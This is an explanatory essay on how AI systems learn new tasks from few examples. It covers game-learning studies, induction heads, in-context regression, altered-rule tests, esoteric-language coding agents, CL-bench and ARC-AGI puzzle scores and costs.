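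The comparison favours EMPA in two ways. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, whereas Double DQN had no built-in knowledge that the screen contained objects. EMPA also described games in the language their designers had used to write them, so its assumptions were bound to fit the games. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the fit is worse. They also say they did not intend Double DQN as a serious competitor, because people usually finish these games while such programs are still acting at random.

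### Better knowledge or a better way of learning

People may learn new games quickly mainly because of prior knowledge. They learn more slowly when a game's familiar clues are hidden, and EMPA learned about as fast as people once it had human-like assumptions. EMPA's results show that a learner can match people in some games using only Bayes' rule, search and suitable prior knowledge. EMPA isn't a neural network, though, and a network with the same assumptions might not learn as fast.

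Others put more weight on how people learn. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* argued that a Frostbite player can switch to a new goal at once because people plan using a model of the game, and the same model works for any goal. EMPA's results also support this view. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with mostly random moves, it failed at about as many games as Double DQN, even though it kept its assumptions about objects. EfficientZero V2 shows that planning can achieve a great deal with little built-in knowledge, at least in games where rewards are easy to find.

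Knowledge and method are hard to separate completely. "Visit whatever stands out" is both an assumption about where useful things are and a way of exploring, so designers who build it into a program change the program's knowledge and its method.

*Odysseus* (2026) tested how much prior knowledge helps a neural network learn. A pretrained vision-language model needed about half as much play to learn a video game as a network that started from scratch. That twofold reduction is far smaller than the gap of about 1,300 to 1 in the smaller platform game. Either pretraining on text and images supplies the wrong knowledge for such games, or this kind of reinforcement learning uses the model's knowledge poorly.

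Byrnes would also count practice inside a learned model, which makes EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer look much less efficient. On the robot-control tasks in the EfficientZero V2 paper, the program simulates 32 situations before each move, so it simulates at least 3.2 million situations over 100,000 real moves.

Replaying old experience raises the same issue. DQN took 50 million actions per game and updated its network once every four actions, or 12.5 million times. At its best setting, BBF makes eight updates per action, or 800,000 in the Atari 100k test. DQN therefore played 500 times as much as BBF but made only about 16 times as many updates. The number of updates is only a rough measure of computation, because each update to BBF's larger network takes more.

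These counts support Byrnes on whether a program learns the way people do, because a player who finishes a new game in two minutes has little time for mental rehearsal.

### New games for current models

In the first results, language models did poorly at learning new games, even though they had been trained on text about keys, doors and thousands of other games, which should help. *Language and Experience* (2025) gave people and programs ten lives to learn each of ten new games. The median person solved nine games, and a theory-based program similar to EMPA solved all ten. Agents that relied on a language model alone never solved more than one level of any game, and in seven games they often solved none.

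More recent models have done much better, although on different games. *Reason to Play* (2026) found that people solved 76% of levels and typically needed 73 steps for their first win on a level. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 87%, and the best models needed about as many steps as people did. Size made a large difference within the Qwen3.5 family, where a model with 9 billion weights solved 50% of levels and one with 397 billion solved 80%.

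*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared agents running Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 with 21 to 30 college students per game. The players had to discover unfamiliar rules over repeated rounds. The best student beat the Opus 5.5 agent in Gemforge and Grapevine but lost to it in Redeye and Model Auditor. The top score from a group that size is a demanding standard, so the agent's wins are stronger evidence about its ability than its losses.

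The students also changed their approach more often. When their score fell in one round, they set a personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The agents tended to repeat a reliable strategy even when a better one was available.

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) also compared people with language agents over repeated games and found that the agents' gains were less steady and didn't last as well. It left out chess and Go because neither current agents nor many people would improve noticeably in a few games. The human results varied widely with attention, motivation and previous knowledge, so a small group of volunteers gives only a rough standard for how fast people learn.

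## Experiments on how language models learn patterns from a prompt

When a language agent improves over repeated rounds of a game, its weights don't change, so everything it picks up comes from the text in its prompt. Chollet doubts that much of this counts as learning. In his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues that a language model stores millions of small text-processing programs during training, and that a prompt only retrieves one and applies it. On this view, a model that continues a list of coded words is applying a routine it stored during training.

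To study how language models learn patterns from a prompt, some researchers examine the inner workings of small networks whose training data they control. Others test large models on tasks that were probably not in their training data.

### How an induction head continues a pattern

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. The layers contain attention heads, each of which compares the list at one position with the lists at earlier positions and copies information from the ones that match best.

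Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Take the sequence "blick dax wug mip blick", where each invented word is one token. The pair predicts "dax" in three steps:

1. A head in an early layer copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The position of "dax" now also holds the information that "blick" came before it.
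2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, starts from the final "blick" and searches for an earlier position marked "preceded by blick". It finds "dax".
3. The induction head copies "dax" forward, which raises the probability that the model's next token is "dax".

If the model outputs "dax", the same steps then give "wug" and "mip". The procedure works for any tokens, even in sequences that never appeared in training. It needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

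Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers at many points during training. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed and the model became much better at using context, measured by how much better it predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the benefit of context, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

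*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights on artificial token sequences, with their induction heads disabled. The two smaller models predicted at chance level, and the largest did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. The sequences consist of repeating patterns, so the test suits induction heads well, but the results show that real language models depend on these heads for this kind of task.

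Induction heads take training to form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the training time until one appears grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

Exact copying explains only a small part of what models do with a prompt. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a model answers "dog", a word that isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar attention heads also work with approximate matches, and they observed some of the same heads taking part in more abstract tasks. They describe their overall evidence for large models as preliminary and indirect.

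### Learning a linear function from examples

Testing whether a network can learn something new from its prompt is easier when we know exactly what it was trained on. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a small transformer, with 9.5 million weights, only on random linear functions.

Each function takes 20 numbers, multiplies each by a hidden coefficient and adds up the results:

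*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀

A prompt contains a series of inputs with their outputs, all from one function, followed by a new input whose output the network has to predict. Garg and colleagues drew new coefficients for the function in each of about 32 million training prompts. They then froze the network and tested it on new functions.

The standard method for this problem is least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error on the examples. If many sets of coefficients fit equally well, the version used here picks the set with the smallest coefficients. No method can do better on these functions. With 20 unknown coefficients and no noise, 20 examples are enough to find the function exactly.

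Errors in the table are scaled so that always guessing zero scores 1. The expected error of least squares after *k* examples is 1 − *k*/20 for up to 20 examples and zero after that. The last column is for a cruder method, which multiplies each example's input by its output, averages the results and scales the average to get its coefficients. With the best scaling, its expected error is 21/(*k* + 21).

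| Examples in the prompt | Least squares | Trained transformer | Scaled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | close to least squares | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.34 |

The transformer didn't get these results by recalling functions from training, since even the closest of the 32 million training functions would give an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 different functions. The closest of those would give an error of about 0.5, yet this network did about as well on new functions as the original one.

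The model also handled some changes that weren't in its training, such as noisy examples. Its errors barely increased when the new input was up to twice as large as usual, though they grew slowly beyond that.

When trained on functions in which only three of the 20 coefficients were nonzero, the network beat least squares and roughly matched Lasso, a standard method for such functions. When trained on small decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the input), it could learn a new tree from 100 examples, and did much better than standard methods. In each case, training had given the network a prior suited to the kind of function it was trained on. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) extended the linear experiments to predicting what an output would have been under different circumstances, which several kinds of network could do.

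### Four accounts of what the network does

For linear functions, the network trained on 10,000 functions is strong evidence against the account that a network has learned a fixed set of tasks and uses the examples only to identify which one applies. Selecting the best stored function would have left an error hundreds of times larger.

Another possibility is that the network performs something like Bayesian inference, as Tenenbaum's model does in the number game. Its predictions would then depend on the prior. If all the prior probability belongs to the 10,000 training functions, the network could never learn a new one. This version fails for the same reason as selection. If the prior instead covers every linear function, with coefficients distributed as they were in training, the Bayesian answer is identical to the least-squares answer. The errors in the table would then be the same whether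 the network does Bayesian inference or least squares.

The variety of training tasks affects whether a network learns a general method. A network trained on a single function could store its coefficients and ignore the examples. With a handful of functions, it could store them all and use the examples to choose among them. As the number grows, storing them gets harder and a general method becomes the easier way to reduce errors. In this experiment, ten thousand functions were enough to produce a general method. This is a single measurement on one simple family of functions, so it doesn't show how much variety a language model would need before it could learn, say, an unfamiliar grammar.

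According to a third account, the network runs a form of gradient descent inside itself. Gradient descent is the technical name for the usual way of training a network, by small corrections to its weights. Here it would adjust a temporary set of coefficients, represented in the network's activity, and leave the real weights alone. If those coefficients start at zero, a single step of gradient descent produces exactly the scaled average in the table. The resulting prediction is

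prediction = *c* · Σᵢ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *x*_new)

where *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the input and output of example *i*, and *c* sets the size of the step. This compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier outputs, weighted by similarity. An attention head does something very close to that, which is why the idea is attractive.

A single step of gradient descent would leave an error of 0.34 after 40 examples, though, compared with the transformer's 0.0006. The network's 12 layers might carry out several steps or a more efficient version of the same procedure. With enough steps, gradient descent also arrives at the least-squares answer, so the final errors again can't be used to tell which method the network used.

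A transformer can also calculate that answer directly. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) derives by hand a set of weights that does this for a function with one input. This proves that suitable weights exist, but training might never produce them.

In the fourth account, the network compresses the examples into a task vector, a compact list of numbers that represents the task, and applies it to the new input. For a linear function, the obvious list is the 20 estimated coefficients. Garg and colleagues found that when the new input changes slightly, the network's prediction changes almost exactly as it would if the network used the true coefficients. The network therefore behaves as if it had such a list, but this doesn't show that it stores one in any particular place. A direct test is to copy the suspected vector into a run without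 examples and see whether the network then performs the task.

Any of the other three processes could produce a task vector, since the vector might be either a label for a stored function or the result of a new calculation. Chollet's description of models "fetching vector functions" combines task vectors with selection. For linear functions, the evidence fits task vectors but counts against selection.

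These results all come from networks trained only on one family of problems. A language model is trained on an enormous mixture of text and may handle different prompts in different ways.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A simple way to test a large model is to change the rules of a task it does well. Its performance should change little if it has learned the general procedure, but drop if it has mostly memorised typical cases.

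Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 such tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63 instead of the usual 62, because 7 + 5 makes one nine and three units. In the chess task, the knights and bishops swapped starting positions, and the model had to say whether a four-move opening was legal. Moving the knight from g1 to f3 is among the most common opening moves in chess, but a bishop on g1 can't legally make that move. Other tasks used a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, guitars with unusual tunings, and logic problems with premises that contradict common sense.

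A model might also fail because it did not understand the changed rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easy check to each task. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (20 follows 18). For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 beat random guessing on most of the altered tasks, but they did consistently and substantially worse than on the normal versions. This suggests that the models had learned partly general procedures and partly methods that only work under the usual rules.

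People would probably also be slower and less accurate in base 9, so a drop in performance isn't enough to show that a model only recites. Comparing the size of the model's drop with a person's under the same conditions would be more informative.

All four models are several generations old, and success by a newer one would be hard to interpret. Chollet complains that developers fix published failures one at a time. In one of his examples, ChatGPT at first said that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because it had so often seen the trick question with equal weights. He reports that more than 25,000 people work full time on training data of this kind. A model that adds correctly in base 9 today might have learned a more general kind of arithmetic, or its developers might have added base 9 problems to its training data.

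### Letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets

Solving letter-string analogies requires very little knowledge. If "abcd" changes to "abce", how should "ijkl" change? Most people answer "ijkm", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

Researchers can make the task less familiar by using a shuffled alphabet. Suppose "e" and "m" trade places, so that "m" follows "d" and "e" follows "l". If "abcd" now changes to "abcm", then "ijkl" should change to "ijke". The rule is the same, but someone who relies on the normal alphabet gets the answer wrong.

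*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) altered the alphabet used in analogy problems by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or by replacing the letters with symbols, and tested separately whether the models understood each new alphabet. According to the review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), Lewis and Mitchell gave problems of this type to 136 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People scored significantly higher than every model, and the models did markedly worse after even small changes to the alphabet.

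If a model had learned to "move to the next item in the list", swapping two letters shouldn't matter much when the prompt includes the new list. The drop suggests that these models relied heavily on the normal alphabet. GPT-4, the newest of the three, dates from 2023, so the result is more useful as an example of how to test for retrieval than as a measure of current models.

A person can find a pattern in one of these puzzles and still give an answer that counts as wrong. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) gives the example of "abc" changing to "abd", followed by "pqrs". The expected answer is "pqrt", but "pqrd" also follows a rule, which is to replace the last letter with "d". The review reports that 39% of people's errors came from applying an alternative rule like this, more than from any other cause.

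The same study of children tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models on the normal alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. Greek is probably unfamiliar to most children of that age, but a large language model will have seen a great deal of it. The invented list is a fairer test because its order is new to the children, the adults and the models.

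### Unfamiliar programming languages

Some programming languages exist mainly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them one unit at a time. Befunge-98 programs sit on a grid that the computer can read in any of four directions. Whitespace ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda builds everything by combining a few basic functions. Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play.

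*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, to be solved in each of these unusual languages. A solution counts only if it passes all six tests. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. With the documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 6.2% of the problems in any of the unusual languages, and none solved a problem beyond the easiest quarter.

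Adding three worked examples hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, although their scores for the individual models show an average gain of only about 0.25. The models also did a little better when they could see the results of running their code and try again up to five times. With this feedback, GPT-5.4 got the highest score, 11.2% on Befunge-98.

The type of mistake differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that ran but did the wrong thing. In the other three, at least 70% of its attempts had errors that stopped them from running. In Whitespace, for example, models often typed visible characters.

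A workshop abstract for *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that examples in a prompt mostly activate what a model learned in training. But the scores were too close to zero to show much about the effect of examples. Three short programs may be too few to teach anyone Brainfuck, and a human programmer who couldn't run the code would also make many mistakes. An earlier study, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, included Pyth, a language based on Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples there raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% because the models could build on their knowledge of Python.

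Results changed greatly once models could work as coding agents, which write files, run programs and correct their mistakes. The project's website, EsoLang-Bench, at first reported a best agent score of 13.8% on Brainfuck. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six agents on four of the five languages. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and could run its code without limit, but could submit at most three answers per problem.

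| Agent's model | SWE-bench Verified, a test on real Python projects | Average over four unusual languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

The models score almost the same on familiar programming tasks but very differently on the unusual languages. A score on familiar tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well a system adapts, as one would expect from Chollet's argument about skill and intelligence.

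The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it by hand. The Brainfuck code `[->+<]` moves the number in one memory cell into the next by repeatedly subtracting one, stepping right, adding one and stepping back until the first cell is empty. A Python function can produce this snippet and keep track of what each cell holds. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed them all.

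GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck show how much each kind of help contributed:

| What GPT-5.4 had or could do | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Documentation and three worked examples | 2 |
| Up to five attempts with feedback from running the code | 5 |
| Unlimited runs and saved files, but writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| The same, and free to write a program that generates Brainfuck | 79 |

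The first three rows come from one study and the last two from the other, so some of the jump from 5 to 29 may be due to other differences in the set-up. The results of 29 and 79 come from the same study and can be compared directly. The gain between them did not depend on Python, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to teach weaker agents the strategy of using a generator and building reusable parts. Written advice helped very little. They then gave the agents a small library of working parts, such as functions for assigning memory cells and printing decimal numbers, but no solved problems. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, up from 5. Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7. Running code more often didn't help agents that were already failing.

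Sharma and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 used, so longer effort doesn't explain the strong agents' success. Once Opus 4.6 had a working set of parts, each further problem took fewer tokens. This is learning within a session, although the lasting part is stored in the agent's files and its weights never change.

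### Learning rules from supplied documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can read a set of rules and apply them, as many jobs require people to do. It used 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks. Specialists spent about 20 hours writing each set and its tasks. Some of the material is invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country. Other documents are altered versions of real ones, or cover specialised subjects that are rare online.

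A language model marks each answer against a list of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average, and the answer has to meet all of them. In a sample of 100 answers, human checkers agreed with over 90% of the marks.

| Model | All tasks | Tasks that require finding a pattern in data or working in a simulated system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 11.7% |
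| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 8.0% |

Dou and colleagues tested ten models from 2025, which averaged 17.2%. Scores fell as the documents got longer. More reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.1's score by only 2.5 points.

The strict marking makes many of the answers look worse than they were. If the requirements were independent, a model that met 92% of them would fully solve only about 24% of tasks. One task asked for a program to send a drone on an urgent delivery, and the user demanded a function that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly said that the manual contained no such function, but it left out the airspace request that the manual required, along with the drone's number and destination, and met two of the four requirements. It had learned something from the manual, but the operator could not have used its program.

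Many failures had little to do with new knowledge. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke formatting instructions, more than half overlooked something in the documents, and over 60% misapplied something (one answer could do all three). People also skip steps in long manuals, so we can't judge from these scores how far models are behind people until people do the same tasks and are marked the same way.

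### Establishing that a task is new

To decide whether a model has learned something from its prompt, a researcher has to know what the model had already learned in training. The makers of leading models keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search it for a particular puzzle. Even a full search might miss the same puzzle in different words.

Researchers have several ways to tell whether a model is learning a pattern from the prompt or recalling it from training. Garg and colleagues created all the training data themselves, which gives the firmest answer but only works for small networks. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by using repeated sequences of random tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^117 possible sequences of length 25, so a random one is almost certainly new to any model. However, random sequences only allow very simple patterns.

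When Dou and colleagues reran their tasks without the documents, the success rate fell below 1%, so the models hadn't memorised the answers. The models could still have learned the kind of reasoning involved beforehand, since the law of an invented country works much like real law. Dou and colleagues accept this, and say that their tasks supply new knowledge but rely on the model's existing ability to reason.

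Sharma and Chopra relied on the scarcity of code in unusual programming languages to limit what models could have learned about them in training. They counted about 685,000 public GitHub projects labelled as Python, against 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. Companies also have little reason to train models on languages that nobody uses at work. But 2,028 projects could still contain a lot of Brainfuck, and hobbyists have published programs that generate it from ordinary code. The strong agents may have encountered the idea of such generators in training, even if they had to build and debug their own.

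A test also becomes less novel after publication, because models can train on its problems. EsoLang-Bench appeared in March 2026, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.4, so that model is unlikely to have trained on the benchmark's problems, though later models may have.

Wu and colleagues assume only that the usual version of each task is far more common than their altered version. They do not claim that the altered tasks are new, which would be harder to defend because base 9 is familiar in mathematics and the swapped pieces occur in a real chess variant.

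Novelty is also a matter of degree. Chollet's formula accounts for this with a term for generalisation difficulty, but nobody can estimate that term for a commercial model without access to its training data. This makes his claim about retrieval hard to test. If a model fails, he can say the task was new to it, and if it succeeds, he can say something similar must have been in the training data. To test the claim properly, he would have to name in advance tasks that current models shouldn't be able to solve if he is right.

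### Retrieval or new learning

*Deep Learning with Python* predicts that a language model is "helpless" when a task has no direct equivalent in its training data. The experiments on linear functions show that this isn't true of all transformers, because the network learned functions very different from any it was trained on.

Chollet could answer that the network had stored one program, "fit a linear function", and that the examples only set its 20 coefficients. This description is reasonable, and nothing suggests that the same network could learn a code for words. But it makes retrieval much harder to distinguish from learning. Tenenbaum's model of the number game also selects from a fixed list of candidate rules, and it predicts people's answers well. A learner that sets the parameters of a very general program can learn many things.

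Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 problems in Brainfuck to solving 64 when it received the library for the language. This is the clearest evidence that models can also combine what they know into programs they have never seen. The library contained no solutions, so the agent had to combine unfamiliar parts differently for each problem. It drew on its experience of combining functions in Python, much as a human programmer would. Haiku 4.5 mostly failed with the same library, so this ability varies a great deal between models.

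Chollet's weaker claim, that deep-learning models can't create new programs on their own while in use, holds up better. With only documentation, GPT-5.4 solved two of the 80 Brainfuck problems. The successful agents could run each attempt and see what went wrong, so they weren't working on their own. Whether their later success counts for or against him depends on whether the learner is the network or the whole system, including its interpreter and files.

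On CL-bench, the ten models solved about 18% of the tasks in which documents stated the rules or procedures, but only about 12% of those in which they had to find a pattern in data or work within a simulated system. People find an unstated rule in the number game after seeing four numbers, and Chollet designed his grid puzzles to test the same ability.

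## Puzzles with a few worked examples: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In 2019, Chollet published his formal measure of intelligence along with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that the solver must work out from a few examples. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The best AI systems solved about 3% of it that May and about 90% in July 2026. This rise could come from better learning within each puzzle, practice on similar puzzles beforehand, or both.

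### A task and its hidden rule

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. A task has two or more demonstration pairs, with a median of three. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that the task's rule produces from it. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver receives one or more test inputs and has two attempts to construct the whole output for each, with every cell correct.

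One of the simplest tasks in ARC-AGI-1 uses grids of three rows and three columns. Each row of the input has one grey cell, and each row of the output is a single colour. The demonstrations might look like this:

| Grey cell in the top, middle and bottom rows | Colours of the output rows |
|---|---|
| left, middle, left | red, yellow, red |
| right, right, right | green, green, green |
| middle, right, middle | yellow, green, yellow |

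The position of the grey cell sets the colour of its row. If the test input has grey cells on the right, in the middle and on the left, the answer is a green row, a yellow row and a red row.

As in the number game, other rules fit the examples too. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes one used by RE-ARC, a program that generates extra examples of ARC tasks. For this task, RE-ARC allows grids of other widths, divides each row into three regions and picks the colour by the region that contains the odd cell. That rule fits every demonstration. But a solver who has seen only grids three cells wide has little reason to think of it, and the test works only if solvers and puzzle-makers find the same rules natural.

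### Secret tasks and human scores

Every ARC task follows a different rule, so that nobody can learn the rule in advance. But the 400 public training tasks cover all the core knowledge that the other tasks use, such as counting and simple geometry, so a system can learn these basics beforehand.

The tasks used for official scores are secret. ARC-AGI-1 has 100 private tasks for competitions. In 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the competitions, added 100 "semi-private" tasks for testing commercial models. These are less secure because they have to pass through the companies' systems. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 private and 120 semi-private tasks.

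Even when test tasks are private, a team learns a little about them each time it changes its program and sees how its score changes. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that competitors received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks between 2020 and 2024.

The human baseline on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98%. Two papers report different scores for the average online worker on the public evaluation tasks, though both cite the same New York University study. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) gives 60.2%, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives 77%.

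For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested 407 people in 90-minute sessions. Between 2 and 10 people tried each task, and the foundation kept a task only if at least two of them solved some or all of it within two attempts. The often-repeated claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore means that for each task the foundation kept, somebody solved it. People solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, and according to Vahdati and colleagues, the average participant scored 60%. Neither programming experience nor a self-reported talent for puzzles clearly predicted success, which supports the claim that the tasks need no special training.

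### Searching for a program

The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force. It used a hand-written library of simple grid operations. For each task, it tried many combinations of these operations, looking for ones that turned every demonstration input into its output. A library of 100 operations gives a million possible three-step sequences, which a computer can check quickly.

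The search uses the demonstrations only to choose a combination, and everything else comes from the person who wrote the library. When the foundation pooled all the entries from 2020, it found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one of them. A method that involves very little learning could therefore solve about half of the test. The foundation designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist such searches, and the 2020 winner scores 1.6% on it.

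Newer programs use a language model to suggest the candidates. Jeremy Berman's system writes possible rules in plain English, checks them against the demonstrations and revises the most promising ones. Hu and colleagues list scores of 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for a version that uses Grok 4. Because of its pretraining, the model tends to suggest plausible rules, so the search can skip most of the absurd ones.

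### Training on the task's own examples

Developers made language models more than 10,000 times larger in scale between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was still only about 34%. It then jumped to 53.5% in the 2024 competition, thanks largely to test-time training, in which a program briefly updates a model's weights on the examples of the task it is about to solve. (Another team reached 55.5% but didn't publish its code, so it couldn't win a prize.)

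Hu and colleagues give a clear account of the method in their own system, a small image-processing network with 18 million weights:

1. The program takes the two to four demonstration pairs and makes variants of them by flipping them, rotating them and swapping colours. In the mirror image of the row puzzle, for example, a grey cell on the left means green instead of red. The network therefore treats each variant as a separate task with its own label.
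2. It trains the network to produce each output from its input. This takes about 70 seconds on one graphics processor.
3. It runs the network on 510 resized and shifted copies of the test input. The two most common answers become its two attempts.
4. For the next task, it starts again from the original weights.

The vote in the third step raised accuracy on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks from 35.9% for a single prediction to 49.8% for the most common answer. One of the top two answers was right on 54.5% of the tasks.

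The network had first trained on about 400,000 generated pairs, 1,000 for each of the 400 public tasks. Without that training, it solved 26.4% of the tasks. So the demonstrations of a single task, together with the network's design, were enough for almost half of its successes.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts with random weights for every puzzle and tries to find the shortest description of that puzzle. It uses no other data, so all its prior knowledge is in the design of its neural network. With only 76,000 weights, it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, at about 20 minutes each on a consumer graphics card, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but they are the clearest evidence from ARC that a neural network can learn a rule from a few examples.

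### Small networks that revise their answers

The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights. It starts with a rough answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that it scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The model learned to revise its answers and work with grids using only ARC data. It then trains briefly on each new task's demonstrations. Its results show that a system can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without what a language model learns about the world. But because it also learned from hundreds of other puzzles in the same format, the results don't show that a few examples are enough to train it.

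### The part played by visual assumptions

A language model usually receives a grid as rows of numbers. In a grid 30 cells wide, each cell comes 30 numbers after the one directly above it, so the model has to infer that the two touch. Hu and colleagues suspected that this mattered, because many ARC rules involve things like reflection, symmetry and falling objects.

They began with a network that treated the cells as a single line, and added visual assumptions one at a time:

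| Assumption added | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | |
| Cells have positions in two dimensions | 43.0% | 16.2 |
| The network reads small patches that can hold several colours | 45.4% | 2.4 |
| A pattern means the same wherever it appears | 48.3% | 2.9 |
| A pattern means the same at any size | 54.5% | 6.2 |

The gain from each assumption depends on when it is added. Removing two-dimensional positions from the finished network lowered its score by only 3.5 points, because the other assumptions made up for much of the loss. Combining this network with a second one and repeating the test-time training raised the score to 60.4%, about the same as the lower estimate for the average person.

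ARC is still fair by Chollet's standards if it requires such assumptions, because the core knowledge he assumes includes geometry. But the results make early failures harder to interpret. A language model that failed an ARC task may have been unable to find a simple rule, or it may have been poor at reconstructing a picture from a string of numbers, and the score doesn't show which. The same visual network scored only 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, or 11.1% in combination, so good visual assumptions are far from enough when a task combines several rules.

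### Language models that reason at length

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and 88% with much more computation. Models of this type write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, in which they can propose a rule, test it on the demonstrations and start again if it doesn't fit. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

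The model finds the rule by in-context learning, with a lot of checking. Its developers trained it beforehand on vast amounts of text and on how to reason, and usually on some ARC tasks.

The company Poetiq built software that has a model repeatedly check and refine its solution. The software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

### Scores and costs

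In May 2025, the best models in the foundation's tests of ARC-AGI-2 scored 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. The rise since then looks like this:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium effort) | 3.0% | not given | ARC Prize |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | 24.0% | $0.20 | ARC Prize |
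| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 | ARC Prize |
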